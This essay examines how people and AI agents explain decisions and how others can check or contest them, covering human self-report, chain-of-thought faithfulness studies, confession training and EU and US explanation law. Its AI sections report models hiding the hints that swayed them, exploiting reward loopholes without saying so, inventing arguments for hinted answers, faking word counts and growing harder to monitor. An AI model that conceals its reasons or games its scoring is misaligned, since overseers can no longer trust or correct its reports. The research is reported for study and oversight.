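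This is good evidence that a score based on simulated action can predict which messages will help real people act. It is less direct evidence about correcting decisions, because the messages explained how to get somewhere, not why something had happened, and every partner had the same goal and the same possible moves. Zhou and colleagues list the fixed listener as a limitation, since people who explain well adjust to what the listener knows and can do.

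### Is usefulness part of explanation at all?

The philosopher Michael Strevens would say that all this work is not about explanation itself. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* quotes him as holding that explanatory facts are out in the world, and that philosophers look at habits of communication only as astronomers look at atmospheric distortion, to see the stars better.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. A bank that tells a rejected applicant "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" has given her a reason but not an explanation. By that standard, the clerk's "I follow the policy" would not be an explanation either.

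Strevens is right that whether the false date caused the refusal does not depend on who is asking. The communication-first account relies on such facts, because on that account a "because" statement is true only when the stated factor is an actual cause. But the refusal had many causes, and the facts about causation don't determine which of them the clerk should mention to a manager who can make one repair, so he also has to know something about her.

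His objection is still a useful warning, because a high goodness score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. The speaker in the model is free to say false things, and is deterred only because false beliefs usually lead the listener to worse choices. Besold and Uckelman also allow an explanation to fall short of the truth if it comes close. Kirfel and colleagues instead weight accuracy separately from usefulness.

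Suppose the clerk says, "Tom changed the delivery date out of spite." Tom, the packer, did enter the date, but only because the software wouldn't print a label without one. The manager corrects the record and the customer gets her money, so the explanation gets a perfect score if the only choice measured is which repair to make. But the manager then disciplines Tom, and the software still requires a delivery date for every parcel.

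## Can an agent's own account of its decision be trusted?

The clerk's remark about Tom was false, and his account of his own decision can be unreliable too. Suppose the customer was shouting, and he would have looked twice at the date if she had been polite. When the manager asks why he refused, he cites the record and leaves out the shouting because he doesn't know it affected him. Or suppose he had already seen the courier's slip and refused to protect his refund bonus. He cites the record again, but this time he knows the bonus was the reason.

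The manager hears the same explanation whether the employee is hiding what influenced his decision or hasn't noticed it, but she would need a different way to find the truth in each case. If she promises not to punish him, he may tell her about the bonus, but a promise can't get him to report an influence he is unaware of.

### People who don't know why they chose

In one test, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who describe the test in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they rely on a theory of what usually causes such choices, for instance that shoppers go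 by the quality of the knit. Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out that people who only hear about a situation tend to name the same causes as the people who were in it.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, reply that the shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right and switched their preference to each new pair unless it seemed worse. If so, position only affected the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said that she liked the feel of the last pair was correctly reporting what she had considered. But even accurate reports wouldn't have helped a shop correct the result, because they gave no sign that it needed to shuffle the stockings to make the comparison fair.

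In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would explain a choice they had never made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one, and asked for reasons. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure psychologists call **choice blindness**. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

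The trick shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody has swapped the photographs. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated it in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, with an interviewer who helped some participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. People also explain their choices fairly accurately when the options have several features, such as flats that differ in size and price. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Morris and colleagues in which the importance people said they gave each feature correlated at about 0.80 with the importance their choices revealed (1 would be perfect agreement). That is the highest correlation observed, and other studies found much lower ones.

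So the manager will probably learn more if she asks early and asks "What did you look at, and in what order?" before "Why did you refuse?" Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued along these lines that people can report what they are attending to more reliably than the causes of what they did. The manager should also avoid suggesting a reason to him ("It was the date, wasn't it?"), since he may sincerely adopt it.

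### People who know and say something else

Weiner and colleagues (1987), in *An Attributional Analysis of Excuse Giving*, asked people about times they had given a false excuse. They had mostly withheld reasons within their control and given reasons outside it instead, as when somebody who doesn't feel like going to a party says his car won't start. Such excuses work because listeners are less angry about things a person couldn't help.

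False excuses predictably lead the person correcting a decision away from the agent's own choices. A clerk who is hiding something will more often blame the computer than his own choice, and his manager will then spend her time checking a computer that works. For the same reason, she can give more weight to an account that makes him look worse.

She can also make it less risky to tell the truth, as aviation has done since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then invited pilots to report such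 mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. An analyst may phone her for details before NASA returns the strip, keeping no record of her name. If she reports a violation and the FAA learns of it some other way, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she reported it within ten days and did not break the rule on purpose. The arrangement does not cover crimes or accidents. Because the reports are confidential but not anonymous, the analyst can ask follow-up questions, which are usually necessary when trying to prevent another crash.

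This protection helps a pilot who knows what she did wrong and fears the consequences. It does little for one who broke a rule deliberately, and nothing for one who misunderstands why she descended too soon, because her honest report will still be wrong. A shop could copy the arrangement by letting clerks report errors to someone who has no say over their bonuses.

### What a model writes before it answers

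The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Communications of the ACM that people who explain how they recognised a cat may mention its pointy ears and tail, but that this doesn't explain why they recognised it. Producing such an account, he said, is a different task. The same worry applies to AI agents built on language models, many of which write out intermediate reasoning, called a **chain of thought**, before they answer. A model that writes "The record gives 1 March, so 40 days have passed" before a refusal could have arrived at the refusal in another way, and written the sentence because similar sentences tend to come before refusals. A developer who reads it may therefore be mistaken if she feels she is watching the model make the decision.

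To check, she would need to know the true reason, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) identifies the lack of any such reference as the main obstacle to evaluating these explanations. Researchers get round it by planting a reason themselves:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
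3. If the model now answers C, they infer that the hint probably made the difference.
4. They read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

When a hint changes a model's answers, the share of explanations that mention the hint is a measure of faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They suggested an answer in the prompt, or arranged the worked examples so that the answers formed a pattern, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

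Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that had. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so people correcting a model shouldn't take length as a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a loophole could earn them a high score. The models learned to use it but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

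Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had influenced them. They least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or gave a user's opinion (53.9%). These results don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because Young tested different models and the rate depends on how the answers are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

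A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. The gap may instead arise because a final answer is usually much shorter and leaves out most of the chain of thought. Either way, a customer or manager who sees only the answer will miss influences that a developer could have read about.

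The size of the problem also depends on how hard the hint is to use. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could normally answer. Simple hints gave the wrong answer outright. Complex hints gave it in coded form, for instance as a piece of arithmetic. The test counted hidden influence as follows:

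hidden influence = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that choose the same option when there is no hint

For simple hints, the result ranged from 0.03 in two of the models to 0.38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but almost always disclosed them. This fits the argument by Emmons and colleagues, whose experiment Dhoot and colleagues were repeating, that the chain of thought has to contain any reasoning the model can't do without writing it down. An agent can therefore hide the influence of a customer's tone more easily than a calculation with six dates.

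There are two reservations about this result. First, the models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, which wouldn't be evidence about their candour either way. Second, nobody had told them to hide anything. They mostly wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a system that reads their reasoning.

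Training can change a model's account of its decision as well as the decision itself. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of the model OLMo-3. After training on example answers, it often worked out the correct answer, noted that a hint pointed to a different one, and wrote that it would follow the hint. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. A developer could correct the earlier version from what it wrote, but with the later version she would look for an error in the argument even though the hint had led to the answer.

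Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives different reasoning for each answer, at least one of those explanations probably doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Models trained to reason did better than others on such tests, but not perfectly.

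### When the reasoning is harder to read

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. First, the model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which researchers can expose by planting hints. Second, the model may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words don't reflect its computation. Researchers test for this by shortening or altering the text and checking how the answer changes. Third, the text may carry hidden information in its exact wording. If it does, rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model perform worse. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports results for all three.

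OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported new difficulties in monitoring the reasoning of their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Still, the more control a model has over its chain of thought, the more that text resembles a statement prepared for an overseer, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

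Even a complete chain of thought may not help the reader find the fault. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three language models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The panel had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case, a model claimed that stray end-of-text characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same character as the function that measures it. The panel unanimously accepted the analysis even though the error was visible in the text, and whether the text was faithful made no difference to whether the panel noticed it. Overall, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from three models as incorrect, although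 it often called the others partly correct.

### What a model can report about itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that any account a language model gives of its own output only looks like an explanation. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text word by word. A real explanation, in his view, would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the internal activity behind the first output, and the model cannot do this if it has no access to them when it writes the explanation. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it stands outside what it is meant to explain.

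The argument depends on that "if". The same parameters produce both the decision and the account of it, so some information about how the model decides might carry over from one to the other. Plunkett and colleagues tested this by giving models preferences that the experimenters knew. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two apartments that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. For every character, a computer drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

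score = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + … + weight₅ × feature₅

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the characters' weights. They then had the models make new choices and inferred from these which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. The characters' weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights in use.

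| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The model before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model after it learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Practice also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and the smaller model's rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest scores approach the best that researchers have found in people.

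So Sarkar's claim is too strong. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since training on the choices may have created a tendency to give matching reports. They also told the models which five features to report on. A model that can report how much weight it gave ceiling height when asked may still fail to mention, unprompted, that a customer's tone affected its decision. In the hint tests, models often left out influences in this way.

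Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured instead how much a model's explanation helps others to predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions, for instance of a patient who may have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Another model then predicted the answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

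gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so all 18 models' explanations contained useful information.

An explanation might help because it draws on the model's self-knowledge, or because any sensible explanation of the answer would help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people with outsiders. The result fell between the two possibilities. Models' own explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, they achieved a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the outsiders' explanations, so a well-informed guess provided about nine-tenths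 of the benefit.

Models therefore seem to have some access to information about how they decide, but too little to make them an authority on it. Sarkar's practical advice still holds. He wants systems to warn users who ask for an explanation, then offer arguments for and against the output, which can help people judge it for themselves. He also accepts, as Zerilli does, that an explanation can be useful without describing the underlying mechanism.

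### Rewarding a model for owning up

Practice at accurate reporting may help when a model omits influences because it has no access to them, but preventing concealment requires different incentives. During training, a model's reward depends on many things, including whether its answer seems correct and whether users like it, so an answer that admits to a shortcut may score worse than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate honesty from the other things that affect the reward.

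After the main answer, the developer asks the model for a second text, the confession. It has to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note anything uncertain. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to satisfy whoever was checking, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

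Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. They point out that, unlike with a real tip line, the model is rewarded for confessing and also keeps what it gained by misbehaving. The FAA's promise to pilots is less generous, since it only removes a penalty and excludes deliberate violations.

In tests meant to provoke misconduct, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of misconduct left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. In another experiment, the model's main answers got worse as it learned to exploit a weak scoring model, while its confessions became more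 accurate. OpenAI thinks a truthful report with evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

That may stop being true. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises an objection about confessions that report nothing wrong. If a model writes "this is fine", the scorer can check the claim only by checking the whole answer, which it may be unable to do. The scorer then rewards any confession it believes, honest or not.

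OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that most missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not recognised. Rewarding candour cannot fix these failures, because they come from what the model does not know. A confession also covers only whether the model did as it was told. The shop's AI agent would have nothing to confess after it read 1 March, applied the 30-day rule and refused the customer. The method would be more useful with the two conflicting rules about delivery dates, because the agent could report which rule it had broken and why it could not follow both.

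### Checking the account

A manager correcting an AI agent often can't tell whether its account is mistaken or insincere, but she may not need to know that to repair the present case. She can test what the account implies. If the agent writes that it refused because of the delivery date, it should decide other cases by the date too. She can check its past decisions, but she has to pick the right ones. If she suspects that it really responds to angry customers, she needs cases where the date and the customer's anger would lead to different decisions.

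| Case | Decision if the date matters | Decision if the tone matters |
|---|---|---|
| Old date, angry customer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Old date, polite customer | Refuse | Pay |
| Recent date, angry customer | Pay | Refuse |
| Recent date, polite customer | Pay | Pay |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the explanations. If customers with late returns are usually the angry ones, the agent's account could correctly predict hundreds of past decisions and still be false.

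Mayne and colleagues show what such a comparison can reveal. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Most people who saw only the first case would have accepted the principle. Depending on the model giving the explanations, between 5% and 15% of them misled all five of the models making predictions about the next case.

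If past decisions don't settle it, the manager can rerun the request with only the date changed. A second refusal would not prove the account false, because the old date and the angry tone might each be enough for a refusal. So she should also keep the old date and change the customer's tone, which the account leaves out. The agent can also suggest a test by saying what change to the request would reverse its decision. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asks models for such changes, then submits the changed input to see whether the answer reverses. How often models passed depended heavily on the model and the task, so an agent that explains its refund decisions accurately may be unreliable about deliveries.

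The manager should run each version more than once, because a model's answers can vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary too. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so if the original case didn't include that request, the manager should leave it out of every run.

Nobody can rerun a clerk's or a pilot's decision, so records matter more for them. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, told Communications of the ACM that assessing liability for an AI system's mistakes requires a detailed audit trail, like the flight-data recorders that investigators use after a crash. If the shop's log shows that the agent never opened the courier's tracking page, then the agent's claim "I checked with the courier" is false. A log is better at refuting an account than at confirming one.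 It can show that the agent opened the order record before it refused, but not that the date in the record caused the refusal.

The record also has to be independent of the agent. Sarkar recounts how lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It said they were, and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of those databases would have shown that the cases did not exist.

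## What must people know to challenge or change an AI decision about them?

A manager who doubts an AI agent's account of a refusal can rerun the request or open the log, but the customer has only her own papers and what the shop tells her, and must decide what to do from those. If the shop's record is wrong, she should send in the courier's slip. If it is right, she could return her next parcel sooner, or complain that 30 days is too short.

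A person who is refused something, such as a loan, can respond by changing her circumstances, correcting a wrong record or contesting the rule. She needs different information for each.

Suppose a bank's program scores applicants with this formula, in which income is in tens of thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

The program approves anyone who scores at least 5. Ruth earns €40,000 and her file shows two missed payments, so she scores 8 − 6 = 2 and the bank turns her down. It could explain the refusal in either of two ways:

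- "If you earned €55,000, we would have approved the loan." (11 − 6 = 5)
- "If you had missed one payment instead of two, we would have approved the loan." (8 − 3 = 5)

Both statements are true of the program. Suppose, though, that Ruth missed only one payment, and that she made the other on time but a clerk credited it to somebody else's account. The second explanation helps her find the error, because she knows how many payments she missed and can prove it with a bank statement. If she gets only the first, she will look for a better-paid job. If she finds one and reapplies, she will get the loan, and she may never learn that she already qualified for it.

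If she did miss both payments, the second explanation is less useful because she can't go back and pay on time, while the first at least gives her a target. If she missed a payment because she was in hospital, she may think it unfair to lose three points for it, and neither explanation includes the bank's reason for setting the penalty at that level.

### The nearest case in which she gets the loan

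Both of the bank's answers are **counterfactual explanations**, which state how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to come out differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give them to anyone who asks about an automated decision. They wanted the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. (Their second aim covers both correcting a record and objecting to a rule.)

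Counterfactual explanations are attractive because they state only how a result depends on facts about the person, so nobody has to describe how the program works inside. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Even this network had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would mean nothing to a student.

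To find one, a computer searches for changed data, x′, that make the following total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the score that the program gives the changed data, and y′ is the score she needs. For Ruth, x is an income of 4 with two missed payments, and y′ is 5. The first term is a penalty for missing the target score. The second, d, measures how far the changed data are from the real ones. The computer repeats the search with increasing values of λ, which increase the penalty, until the score is close enough to y′. The search is similar to training a model, except that it adjusts the data instead of the model's weights.

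The answer depends heavily on how the bank measures distance. One option is to square each change and add up the squares. Wachter and colleagues prefer to take the plain size of each change, divide it by how much that factor typically varies between people, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all factors of |change in the factor| ÷ typical variation of the factor

They measure the typical variation by the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the median value. The table shows the nearest approved case for Ruth under three choices.

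| How the bank measures distance | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | €44,600 | 1.31 |
| Plain changes, if incomes typically vary by €10,000 and missed payments by 1 | €40,000 | 1 |
| Plain changes, if incomes typically vary by €20,000 and missed payments by 1 | €55,000 | 2 |

The first result is useless because nobody can miss 1.31 payments. Squaring favours many small changes over one large one, while the plain sum tends to change as few factors as possible, which makes the explanation easier to follow. The other two results are the bank's two answers. Ruth's file is the same in both rows, so whether she is told about the payment depends only on the spread of other applicants' incomes.

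Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with the law students. When they used squared distances, the search gave some students a race of −0.3 or 0.9, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search changed one student's average grade from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. The weighted plain sum gave more sensible results, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score."

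For these reasons, they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one. The bank can find them by starting the search from different random points. Ruth should have received both answers because she, unlike the bank, knows which item in her file is wrong.

### When the change is one she can't make

For the two Black students among the examples, the program changed the student's race. One of them was told, in effect, that he would have had an average predicted score if his LSAT score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and he had been white. This is absurd as advice about what to change, but it is strong evidence for contesting the rule, because it shows the network's prediction for him depended on race.

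But an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the factors behind a decision. In the same experiment, the explanations for white students didn't mention race, although the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues accept that large statistical comparisons are a better way to uncover bias than explanations of individual decisions. A rejected applicant can suspect a biased rule from her own explanation, but she will usually need data about other people to prove it.

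Someone who wants to change her circumstances needs recourse, which has to be something she can actually do. To find it, the bank would have to search through actions instead of data:

1. List the actions that the applicant could take, and leave out those she can't, such as changing her age.
2. Work out what each action would do to every factor in the score, including its side effects.
3. Keep the actions after which she would score at least 5.
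4. Of those, offer the ones that cost her least in money, time and effort.

The second step requires a causal model like the one for Alice's tan. A counterfactual explanation holds everything else constant, but real actions usually change other things too. Suppose Ruth takes a €55,000 job in another city. During the move, a bill goes to her old address and she misses a third payment. Her score is now 11 − 9 = 2, the same as before. The bank's statement about €55,000 was true, but it described a case in which only her income changed.

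An action can also help in ways that a list of changed data doesn't suggest. If the bank counts only payments missed in the last two years, and Ruth's older missed payment was 20 months ago, she can get the loan by waiting four months and paying on time until then. She wouldn't learn this from the explanation "If you had missed one payment instead of two."

In medicine, changes in the data are even harder to turn into actions. Wachter and colleagues also built a model that estimated women's risk of diabetes from eight measurements. According to one explanation, a woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. A patient can't choose her insulin level, and a drug or diet that altered it would probably alter her weight and blood sugar too. Wachter and colleagues agree that a doctor choosing a treatment may need a causal model. They left one out because causal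 models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and because they wanted instead to help people check their data for errors.

For that use, holding everything else constant is a reasonable assumption. When a clerk credits a payment to the wrong account, the error changes only one entry in Ruth's file. So the plain counterfactual is better suited to correcting a record than to planning the next two years.

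### Advice that expires and rules that leak

Suppose Ruth stays in her city, reaches €55,000 after two years and applies again with the same two missed payments on file. By then the bank has raised the pass mark from 5 to 6. She scores 5, and the bank refuses her a second time. The explanation was true when she got it, but it described a program the bank no longer uses.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. It could instead keep using the old model for people it has already refused. Either would make the bank bear the risk of its own changes. Without such a promise, the bank should tell Ruth that its requirements may change, since she might turn down other opportunities in order to meet them.

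Someone who contests a past decision needs to know instead how the old model treated her, even if the bank has since replaced it. The bank should therefore compute the explanation when it makes the decision, or keep a copy of the model so that it can compute one later.

Banks also worry that applicants will use explanations to game the system. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals carry less of this risk than fuller disclosure, if organisations limit how many they give. For a simple rule, the limit would have to be very low. Ruth's two answers give her two points on the line between approval and refusal, which are enough to determine the line if it is straight. If she guesses that the formula is a weighted sum, she can work out that one missed payment lowers her score as much as €15,000 of income raises it, and then which other combinations of income and missed payments would be approved.

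Whether this does any harm depends on what the factors measure. If a higher income makes people better able to repay, an applicant who raises hers to get the loan also becomes a safer borrower. But suppose the bank gave extra points for applying in the morning, because morning applicants had repaid more often in the past. Like the barometer's needle, the time of day would only be a sign of something else. Once people knew about the extra points, they would apply in the morning to get them, and the time of day would stop predicting repayment.

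The fear that people will game the system is a poor reason to keep them from correcting errors. If the bank tells Ruth, "Our file shows two missed payments, in March and in June," she can find the mistake without learning how many points the bank deducts for a missed payment. The bank would have to disclose more to help her change her circumstances, and still more to defend the rule.

### What European law requires

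The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, contains several rights that bear on a refusal:

- **Access (Article 15).** A person can obtain a copy of the data that an organisation holds about her.
- **Rectification (Article 16).** She can have inaccurate data corrected.
- **Information about the logic (Article 15(1)(h)).** If a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects, she can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".
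- **Safeguards (Article 22).** Such decisions are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or she has explicitly consented. When the ground is contract or consent, she can ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.

People can use their rights of access and rectification to correct a record, but these rights alone can be laborious to use. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that organisations did not have to tell people which data had most influenced a decision, so someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items. Ruth would not think to check the payments unless she knew they mattered.

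In 2017, Wachter and colleagues also argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The only passage that mentions one is Recital 71, part of the preamble, which has no legal force of its own. Other lawyers disagreed, and the EU's highest court took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it had reached the result, Dun & Bradstreet said this was a trade secret. It gave her a score based on certain facts about her, which it said it had weighted equally. But that score rated her a very good credit risk, so it couldn't explain why the phone company had turned her down. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. The authority responsible for enforcing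 the ruling then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, and she had to go back to court.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The court said the main purpose of this right is to let them give their point of view and contest the decision effectively. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

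The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. CK had received a clear and even flattering account, but it did not describe the assessment that lost her the contract. If the national court finds that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

The court also suggested that the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed, and it would help people who want to change their circumstances, although the court's stated concern was with contesting decisions. But a bank could give Ruth this kind of explanation by telling her only about her income, and she still wouldn't find the error. The court's other requirement, that she can understand which of her data the bank used, protects her better.

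Checking whether an explanation is true is harder for the person. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could compare her own. The Court of Justice did not require this. An organisation that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance. This is a sensible compromise, but CK may depend on an official to check the explanation for her.

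It is also unclear what happens after someone contests a decision. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

1. A person decides afresh and ignores the program.
2. A person decides afresh and takes the program's assessment into account.
3. A person checks the data and the processing, and the program decides again.
4. The program decides again without anyone's help.

An explanation of the original decision makes little difference to the outcome under the first arrangement, but it can show the applicant what to object to under the other three. Under the third, Ruth would get her loan as soon as someone corrected the file. Under the fourth, she would get it only if her objection led to a correction, since otherwise the program would read the same file and refuse her again. Under the first two, a person makes the new decision, so it is no longer fully automated and Ruth would lose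 the Article 22 safeguards if she wanted to challenge it.

### The AI Act and American credit notices

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 because a person makes them with a program's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these, when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision seriously affects someone. The person affected can obtain an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", unless other EU law already gives them that right. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

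Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, amendments came into force that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The *National Law Review* reported that month that the duties would now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for others. The postponement may not cover Article 86, because the postponed duties are mainly those of the companies that make and use the systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act. But Article 86 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether Ruth could rely on it before December 2027.

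American law is narrower and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. Citing internal standards or policies isn't enough, nor is telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The clerk's "I follow the policy" would break this rule at an American lender. Lenders usually comply by choosing up to four reasons from a standard list. One such reason is that card balances are too high compared with the credit limits. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute any errors.

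Ruth might learn from an American notice that the lender refused her because of missed payments and insufficient income. She would then know to check her payments, but not that an income of €55,000 was enough or that one payment made the difference.

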